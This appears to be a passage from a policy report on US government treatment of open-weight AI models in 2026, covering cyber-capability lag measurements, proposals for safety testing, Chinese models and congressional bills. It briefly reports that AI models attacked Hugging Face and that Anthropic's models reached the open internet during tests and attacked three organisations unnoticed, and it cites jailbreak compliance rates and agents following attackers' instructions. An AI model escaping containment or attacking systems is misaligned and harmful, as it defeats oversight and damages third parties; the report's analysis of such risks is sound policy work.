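He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that this risk doesn't depend on whether a model's weights are open, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

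His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. Open weights could make these risks worse, whichever country they come from. But a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. His proposal would go further than the current federal review, which exempts American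 open models.

The testing rule would probably be harder on open models, even though it sounds neutral. If two models were equally able to help with a cyberattack, the closed one might pass because its developer can watch for misuse and block it, while the open one would have to be safe even after a user had removed its safeguards. This tests the public risk fairly, but it could effectively ban open releases at the frontier. Amodei says that testing should determine how much extra risk open models pose, and he mentions research on making them safer.

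He also rejects the industry letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where an attack might need only a capable model and widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from rules that held back free competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) made this point about closed developers in general and reported that critics, including David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites one of Axios' sources as saying that several times a year, the biggest AI companies or groups allied with them ask officials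 to ban open models. Amodei replies that he has never aimed to protect American companies from competition. His measures on chips and distillation would mainly hurt Chinese rivals, but mandatory testing would also burden Anthropic.

Nvidia has the opposite interest, because open models help it sell chips and chip controls lose it customers in China. Cloud companies that signed the letter can rent out machines to run open models. OpenAI's interest is less clear, because it signed the letter within days of the Axios report that it had united with Anthropic against open models. Because companies on both sides have so much money at stake, tests by organisations that don't sell models deserve more weight.

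### How many months behind

AISI gave several models 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, was about five months behind.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network by themselves. The attack spans about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

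AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders responding to the attack, so a model that did well might still fail against a well-protected company. Together the two tests gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reached a similar result. Its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found the model comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber abilities, but only to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall abilities. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall.

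In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written in October for the research group Epoch AI, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry estimated the lag using an index that combines the results of several cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report index scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, the best open model, 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 171 for the two leading closed models. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

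The newest result, from December, is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI used three new simulated networks with stronger security and concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same.

| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
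| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| NIST, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

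Epoch AI's figure is six to seven months because it counted back from October, when it published the estimate, while AISI compared release dates. Epoch AI's scores give a lag of four to five months if counted AISI's way, from the announcement of GLM-5.3 in mid-August. The two headline figures therefore don't show that open models fell further behind between July and October.

A model that ranks high in general ability can still trail the leaders by a wider margin in hacking. Kimi K3 came third on a general index in July. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested whether it could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

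That comparison, though, overstates how useful the closed models are to an attacker. As TechInformed pointed out, the institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, but the versions on public sale have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal may therefore find a weaker model more useful if the stronger ones refuse to help.

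Open models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one full run on AISI's 32-step network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### What defenders can do with the time

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time". Defenders with access to closed models can see what attackers may soon be able to do without restrictions, and can find and fix flaws first. Anthropic and OpenAI have programmes that give selected security firms and researchers early access for this purpose.

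The events of 2026 show roughly how long defenders have before open models catch up with closed ones. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as the newer Claude Mythos 5, so defenders who started work in April had about seven months.

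That is plenty of time to update a web browser, but a hospital may have scanners that only the manufacturer can update, and a water company may shut down its control systems for maintenance once a year. Organisations like these may need other protection, such as keeping old equipment off the internet.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October report in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Once a fix is public, users may have much less time to install it than the lag suggests. The cybersecurity newsletter Risky Business, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that organisations need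 to prepare now.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, thinks people have exaggerated the danger. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had become open-weight in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that more than a month after its weights came out there was little public evidence of new harm. He reconsidered after a wave of serious software flaws came to light later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it.

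He is right that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Criminals also need to reach their victims and avoid detection. But his evidence was weak, because a month is a short time and GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test of his prediction, and its weights have been public only since November.

There is some evidence of actual misuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. However, an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the report alone does not show that the attackers needed open weights.

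### Open weights and Chinese origin

Open weights and Chinese AI raise different concerns, though officials often discuss them as one problem. The concern about open weights is that anyone can misuse a capable model after downloading it, whether Alibaba or Amazon trained it. Chinese models raise concerns that they may repeat Communist Party positions, write insecure code or be easy for attackers to manipulate, and that their success may strengthen companies that help the Chinese military.

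A model's Chinese origin is a greater concern when the model is closed, because users have to send their data to its developer. A US company that runs an open Chinese model on its own servers avoids sending its data, though the model's other faults remain.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek mostly concerns faults in particular Chinese models. NIST found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

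Open weights alone probably don't explain the difference. The American systems in the study, as listed in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, include OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. If the test of malicious requests included it, it must have refused far more often than DeepSeek did. Weak safeguards are partly the developer's choice. Still, the test measured safeguards as developers supplied them, and a determined user could remove gpt-oss's safeguards too.

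Chinese models differ from one another too. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". It also found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic (NIST). The Kimi finding is hard to reconcile with the claim in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that each new Chinese model follows the party line more closely across languages.

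That article, which the Washington think tank CNAS also posted on 17 August, has the most detailed plan for dealing with Chinese models. It proposes three steps:

1. **Test.** CAISI and its foreign partners would test Chinese models soon after release and publish the results. The author thinks $60 million a year would pay for this and puts much of the past delay down to indecision at the Commerce Department, where results for one DeepSeek model sat for months after a test that took a week.
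2. **Standardize.** NIST would work with American developers on standards for hidden backdoors, resistance to manipulation and alignment with a foreign adversary. The standards would be voluntary at first, but cloud companies might adopt them to reassure customers, and the government could later write them into contracts.
3. **Restrict.** Commerce could use its powers over foreign information technology to stop American firms from hosting models that posed too great a risk. It has used these powers against one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and against a whole category, Chinese technology in connected cars.

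The author opposes an immediate ban because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to allies. The plan would make it harder for American businesses to unknowingly adopt a bad model, but would do very little about misuse, because a criminal can run a downloaded file without an American cloud company's permission.

The plan also leaves a practical problem with derivative models. If an American start-up retrains a Qwen model and sells the result, officials would have to decide whether it still counts as Chinese. Testing the finished product would be more useful than classifying it by its origin.

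The Just Security article *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also supports this approach. It proposes giving every capable model the same safety tests and allowing only those that pass into the American market. It describes special treatment of Chinese models as protectionism. China already screens AI models before companies can offer them to the public there, though mainly for political content.

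### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that controls can reduce the risks of published models, but "only at the right chokepoints". The June order to Anthropic had a chokepoint because one company decided who could use the models. An open model has no such chokepoint after release, because its developer can no longer decide who uses it.

A developer needs advanced chips to train its next model, and running a very large one takes a lot of computing power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so almost nobody can run it at home. The government can still influence who buys chips and, to some extent, who rents them. These controls can slow the development of later models and limit large-scale use of current ones, but they do little about a small model that fits on a laptop.

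The benefit of controls on distillation is more doubtful. The White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. Lambert thought Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3, and Dean Ball of OpenAI did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. If they are right, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers less than Amodei expects.

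A licence requirement for publishing weights would act earlier, but it would face a constitutional problem in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### How supporters of open weights reply

Closed models have caused serious incidents too. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic later reported that its models had reached the open internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Neither company noticed at the time. These incidents are a strong argument for testing closed models as well, which Anthropic supports, but a weaker defence of open release, because both companies could restrict their models once they knew what had happened.

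Supporters also say that open models help defenders and let outsiders find flaws. AISI agrees that some safety research requires the weights. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, which AISI had just identified as the most cyber-capable open model it had tested. According to Uren, the company used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The ability to understand an attack is hard to separate from the ability to carry one out, so a rule that kept such models from the public would also have kept GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face.

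The hardest objection to answer is that limiting American releases leaves Chinese ones available. Soon after the June order against Anthropic (the next day according to Lawfare, 16 June according to CAISI), Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it. Hedlin concludes that the United States should build safer open models, or it will cede the field to China.

The case for caution depends on what an American company wants to release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's estimate, so publishing another model like it would give attackers almost nothing they don't already have. Publishing the weights of today's best closed model would give them something new and leave defenders no more time to prepare for its abilities. A sensible policy could therefore be relaxed about most American open releases and strict about any that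 went well beyond what was already available.

The Chinese supply may not last either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance them. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on open models. If China did restrict them, American limits would do more to reduce the risk, but American businesses that relied on Chinese models would also need domestic ones more.

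### A trade between openness and safety

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed a middle course. American AI companies want Congress to give them a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose granting it on two conditions. Companies that used it would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, and each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

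The schedule would let businesses that build on American open models know whether and when to expect a better version, which they can't now because releases are voluntary and irregular. The evaluation would address the main argument for caution, because it would happen before publication, while the developer can still change its mind. The government would not have to pay for the models, and a company that didn't want to publish its weights could do without the safe harbour.

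The timing would be difficult to get right. Open versions published a year after the closed ones would add little risk, but developers would have no reason to give up better Chinese models for them. If companies published after one month, the models would be very attractive, but defenders would lose most of their preparation time. The best Chinese open models are about three months behind in general ability and four or five in hacking, which leaves a fairly narrow window in which an American release could compete without helping attackers much.

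A company could widen that range by making the open version good at ordinary work but poor at hacking. Moonshot says it tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but AISI still found the model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks.

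## What the US government has done about open-weight models

Since July 2025, the Trump administration has praised American open-weight models, spent a little money on them and, according to press reports, kept them out of its main system for reviewing new AI. Its most drastic known action against AI models targeted two closed ones. Its position on Chinese open models has been much less settled, and it has threatened several times to act against them.

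| Date | Action | Treatment of American open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Favours them |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on advanced AI | Barely touches them |
| 5 June 2026 | National security memorandum | Mildly favours "open-source technologies" |
| 12 June 2026 | Export-control directive to Anthropic | Leaves them alone, restricts two closed models |
| 21 July 2026 | Research budget memorandum | Ignores them |
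| August 2026 | Framework for reviewing new models | Exempts them, according to press reports |
| 17 August 2026 | Strategy and critical technologies list | Ignores them |
| September 2026 | Treasury secretary's statement to Congress | Favours them |

### The AI Action Plan and what came of it

When Trump returned to office, the government did not restrict the publication of model weights. The Biden administration's last export rule on AI, issued in January 2025, covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. Trump's Commerce Department abandoned the whole rule that May.

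The White House supported open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It argued that start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments can keep sensitive data to themselves, and that academics often need the weights for rigorous experiments. It added that open models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value", which is close to the argument Schiffer made a year later. But it left developers to decide whether to release a model.

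Only one of the five recommendations that follow mentions open models. Under it, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, would bring companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The agency does not seem to have announced any result.

The other four would help AI researchers and start-ups whether or not they publish their weights. The two that have probably made the most progress concern the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time, data and models from government and industry. Later in 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for a permanent operations centre. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee has also approved the CREATE AI Act, which would give the programme a firm legal basis. The committee's *Chairman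 Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists the act among ten AI bills passed together.

The White House also wanted a financial market for computing power, with spot and forward prices like those for commodities, so that start-ups could buy capacity without signing long contracts. A year later, Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter were still asking the government to widen start-ups' access to computing power.

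The remaining recommendation was for OSTP to publish a new national plan for AI research and development. The July 2026 budget memorandum discusses federal AI research at length without mentioning such a plan, which suggests that OSTP had not finished it.

The clearest financial support for open models came from outside these five recommendations. In August 2025, NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, to build fully open models for scientists. NSF had almost certainly been considering the proposal before the Action Plan came out, so the plan was at most part of the reason for the funding. NSF funded the project even though the 2024 critical technologies list, then in force, also had no entry for open-weight models.

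CAISI also tested Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, as another part of the plan recommended. Its published evaluations do not restrict anyone, but they give American businesses a reason to prefer a domestic model if a good one exists.

### June 2026: an order, a memorandum and a shutdown

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It lets the government spend up to 30 days before launch reviewing powerful new models for national security risks, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. The review is voluntary, and the order left the details of the review to a framework that officials would write over the summer.

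National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters that the order "also includes open-source scanning and deconfliction". He probably meant searching open-source software for security flaws and stopping several teams from working on the same flaw at once. If so, the order does very little for open-weight models, because most open-source software has nothing to do with AI models. Semafor took his remarks as a sign that the administration wanted to strengthen the American open-source AI industry, and it may be right.

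The national security memorandum of 5 June has a similar ambiguity. The White House's fact sheet on it, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says agencies must "adapt the best commercial and open-source technologies for mission use". That description covers open-weight models, but also ordinary open-source software such as Linux. Still, it is an instruction, and an intelligence officer who wanted to retrain an American open model on classified reports could cite it with some confidence. The memorandum is also more binding than the critical technologies list.

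The memorandum mostly addresses dependence on suppliers in another way. Besides banning vendor kill switches, it directs agencies to quickly bring in models from several vendors. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

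Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, describes using rival vendors as a hedge against any one of them becoming a choke point. Neither he nor Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, discusses open weights.

A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive to Anthropic, which led the company to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 worldwide. The directive, which the department later lifted, concerned only those two closed models. Commerce would have struggled to apply a similar directive to an open-weight model, because export rules generally don't cover information that is already public.

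The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. In August, five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, complained that such unpredictable treatment of American models would drive customers to foreign models, including Chinese ones.

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and that the senators missed this. The delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use much cheaper Chinese open models for routine analysis. A company that divides its work this way would probably do so without the Commerce directive. Bresnick also told Gioino that the administration's unpredictability makes things worse. The June restrictions may have helped open models a little, but the administration almost certainly did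 not intend that.

### July 2026: silence in one document and threats in an interview

The research budget memorandum of 21 July does not mention open-source or open-weight models. Kratsios and Vought use "open" to describe other things, such as the interfaces they want scientific instruments to have so that researchers can connect the instruments easily.

Some of their instructions could still help. They tell agencies to prioritize AI work that "industry is unlikely to pursue on its own" and to make computing time easier for students and small teams to get. A university group building free safety tests for open models could make a good case under both. A company seeking help to train a general-purpose open model would have a harder time, because Kratsios and Vought do not want federal money going to areas of AI research that already have plenty of private capital.

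This may explain why the list later omitted open models. If OSTP thought Nvidia, Amazon and others were already paying for them, it might not have thought they needed special attention in a document about research. But the same reasoning would apply to foundation models in general, which are on the list.

On the day of the memorandum, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed Chinese open models on Fox Business. He said the administration supported open-source models but opposed intellectual property theft, and would examine leading Chinese models for signs of it. Developers found to have stolen from American companies could face sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

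He was mainly concerned about distillation. He compared the resulting models to counterfeit goods and raised the possibility of requiring companies that use Chinese AI to tell their customers, MeriTalk reported.

Bessent's threat followed weeks of talk in Washington about a White House move on Chinese open models, which Albergotti (2026) described in *Washington confronts China’s open-source models*. Officials had been considering their options for much longer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* and other reports describe several:

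- **A condition on hosting.** In 2025, the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- **Trade restrictions.** The Commerce Department weighed supply-chain rules and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.
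- **A warning.** The National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office considered advising against the use of Chinese models.
- **A procurement ban.** Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted on Slashdot from a CNBC report, suggested that the government could stop its agencies and contractors from using Chinese models.

These measures would have very different effects on someone who already has the weights. A liability rule would make American cloud companies more cautious about offering Kimi K3 but would not affect a researcher who runs a small Qwen model on a laptop. The Entity List is poorly suited to this purpose because it mainly controls what Americans send to a foreign company, not what they download from it. An official warning would have no legal force, though many banks and hospitals would probably follow it. Chan considers a complete ban impossible.

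All four depend on where a model comes from and would not restrict American open models. They could help American developers by weakening their cheapest competitors. But they would also take good free models away from American start-ups that build on them, while the domestic alternatives are weaker.

### The August framework that nobody can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for the June order's reviews, and the next day it met technology companies to discuss it. Gioino reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and suggested changes in late July. The White House did not publish the text, so everything known about how the framework treats open models comes from journalists and their sources.

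By these accounts, a company with a powerful new closed model can submit it before release for the government to review under security terms that both sides have agreed to. Companies have no legal duty to take part, although Axios quotes a source who said the system relies on their wish to be in the government's "good graces".

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, citing three people familiar with it. Axios described slightly different wording, reporting that the framework explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models "once they've been released".

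According to Dahlkamp and colleagues' report, the developer of an open model faces no review. Read literally, Axios' account means only that the government has promised not to use the framework against a model after publication, so it could still ask to see one beforehand. The first reading is more likely, since Axios also describes the administration as leaving open models outside the framework, but nobody outside the government and the companies involved can check.

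The exemption spares American open developers delay and paperwork, and it adds little risk as long as their models trail the best Chinese ones. But if an American company were about to publish the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones, the framework would exempt that release, even though it would need checking the most.

The exemption also does nothing about Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it depends on voluntary cooperation before release. He said officials were still separately negotiating restrictions on Chinese models.

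Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption might give Chinese open-source companies a boost. Any boost seems likely to be small, because Moonshot was unlikely to submit its models to Washington under any framework. Chan took the exemption as a sign that the administration was more afraid of a few companies dominating closed AI than of Chinese competition.

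CBS News reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the arrangement covers as an unanswered question. Conner describes the arrangement as, in effect, a system for licensing models, despite its voluntary label. If he is right, the exemption matters more than it first appears, because it spares open models a de facto licensing requirement.

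The White House finished this framework two weeks before it released the strategy, so at least some officials had been thinking carefully about open models that summer and had decided to leave them alone.

### Bessent goes to Congress

In September, about four weeks after the strategy came out, Bessent told Congress that the United States needed more open-source AI models to compete with China. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he again accused Chinese companies of distilling closed American models. He also described Anthropic's Mythos as a step towards artificial general intelligence.

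His two complaints are consistent. If Chinese developers can learn from closed American models and give the results away, keeping American models closed does not stop those results from spreading. Publishing good American models would not stop distillation either, but it would give users an alternative to the copies.

This is the clearest statement in favour of open models by a senior official since the release of the strategy, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the administration had downgraded them in August. But Bessent runs the Treasury, which does not fund AI research or keep the critical technologies list. He also urged lawmakers to act and did not announce a programme of his own.

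Later that month, as Trump prepared to host Xi Jinping in Washington, Hedlin wrote that surprisingly little attention had gone to what the government should do about increasingly capable open models. Officials had in fact been discussing the question for more than a year, but they had not produced a public policy that covered American and Chinese open models together.

### What Congress has before it

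Congress had its own warnings about China's lead in open models well before the list appeared. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) described how releasing models for free helps Chinese developers. Many people adopt the models, the developers use that experience to improve the next versions, and more people adopt those. Luong works for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

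On 30 June, a House committee held a hearing on bills about technologies including semiconductors, quantum engineering, biotechnology and open-source AI. In *Testimony of Jedidah Isler, Ph.D*, Isler (2026) told the committee that the bills shared a premise about American leadership in "critical technologies". At least one witness had therefore treated open-source AI as a critical technology seven weeks before the White House published a list without it.

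The main bill on the subject is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152), which Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). That was ten days after the strategy came out, but lawmakers were already working on the subject by the June hearing, so the bill was probably not a response to the omission.

A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by Evans's office, says the bill would require the Commerce Department to identify what prevents people from adopting American open models, work with companies and start-ups to remove those barriers, and assess the risks of leading models from foreign adversaries. The department would then publish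 comparisons of the American and foreign models' cost, performance and adoption.

The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) likewise describes a bill that would promote American models and publicise the dangers of Chinese ones. A small manufacturer choosing between Qwen and Nemotron has to rely on vendors' benchmarks or run its own tests. An official comparison would help if Commerce published it quickly, because a table of six-month-old models would be of little use.

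The bill promotes only models that "U.S. persons" develop and make available, and excludes those from "covered nations" or companies under their control. Officials would again have to decide whether American versions of Qwen qualify. Evans' office mentions no grants or computing time, so the bill would make it easier to find customers for American open models without paying anyone to build them.

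Congress seems to have held no further vote on the bill by early December. If it does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, Evans or another member will have to introduce it again.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, a separate draft bill in the House would have the Government Accountability Office audit the protection of AI model weights and the security of the open-source ecosystem. It would also require AI companies to give open-source developers access to advanced models that can find and fix flaws. Like the June executive order, the bill seems to be more about open-source software than open-weight AI.

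Some members of Congress don't think the administration has done enough. Two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. House committees jointly investigating Chinese AI are also asking whether the country has a "sufficient open-weight AI strategy". A committee aide, quoted on Slashdot from the CNBC report, said they did not want American companies and cyber defenders to have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

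On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies such as Microsoft, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that industries across the economy benefit from these models, including through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

BSA had set out a fuller position in August. *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) calls for federal purchasing that does not rule out open models, official guidance on checking where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it, and public investment in shared security tools. It would also make organisations responsible for how they use a model, not for how its developer released it, though this rule does little about criminal use.

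This request is more modest than Tucker's or Bessent's. BSA does not ask the government to prefer open models, and its members sell software that works with both kinds. Its August statement does not mention China, although the restrictions officials have discussed are aimed at Chinese models. A business that wants to be free to choose any open model might welcome Evans' guidance on risks but would dislike a ban. In December, BSA was still asking lawmakers to "preserve" access, which suggests that no general ban was in force and that companies considered one possible.

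### The plan that has not appeared

OSTP does not appear to have published the more detailed AI plan that the August strategy led readers to expect. In early October, the White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presented the July 2025 Action Plan as the government's plan and listed no newer one. There is no sign of a successor over the next two months, so there is no official text showing how the administration would treat open weights at "the next level of detail".

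A plan could exist without appearing on the website. The most recent executive order and fact sheet there were both from June, so its editors may be slow to add documents. OSTP could also have completed a plan without publishing it, as the White House did with the review framework. Even if there is no plan, OSTP has not broken any commitment, since the strategy set no deadline.

The 2025 Action Plan remains the administration's fullest public statement on open models. It says America needs "leading open models founded on American values".

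### Choice, division or oversight

There is almost no evidence that the White House left open-weight models off the list because it had turned against them. It had exempted open models from its new reviews two weeks before the decision, and Bessent asked Congress for more of them a month after it. The White House did not withdraw the Action Plan.

A divided administration is a more plausible explanation, because officials disagreed or at least hesitated about Chinese models. They considered liability rules, trade restrictions, warnings and sanctions for more than a year without settling on a public policy. An entry for "open-weight models" would have covered Kimi and Qwen as well as Nemotron, and someone might have found that awkward less than a month after Bessent threatened Chinese developers.

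But this explanation assumes the list's drafters worried about how an entry would look, and other entries suggest they did not. The list includes hypersonic missiles and drone swarms, which China also builds. There is also little public evidence of disagreement about American open models. Cairncross, Bessent and the White House adviser David Sacks have all supported them, and Kratsios signed the Action Plan.

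The record best fits an oversight, in the broad sense that nobody responsible for the list thought open weights needed their own entry. OSTP's July memorandum had the same omission. Most of the government's activity on open models that summer came from others, including the cyber director's office, the Treasury and the officials who wrote the review framework. The public record does not show whether the drafters forgot the subject or thought "Foundation models" covered it.

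An early draft of Appendix A would be better evidence than any of these policies. If the draft listed open weights and someone later deleted the entry, the case that the omission was deliberate would be much stronger.
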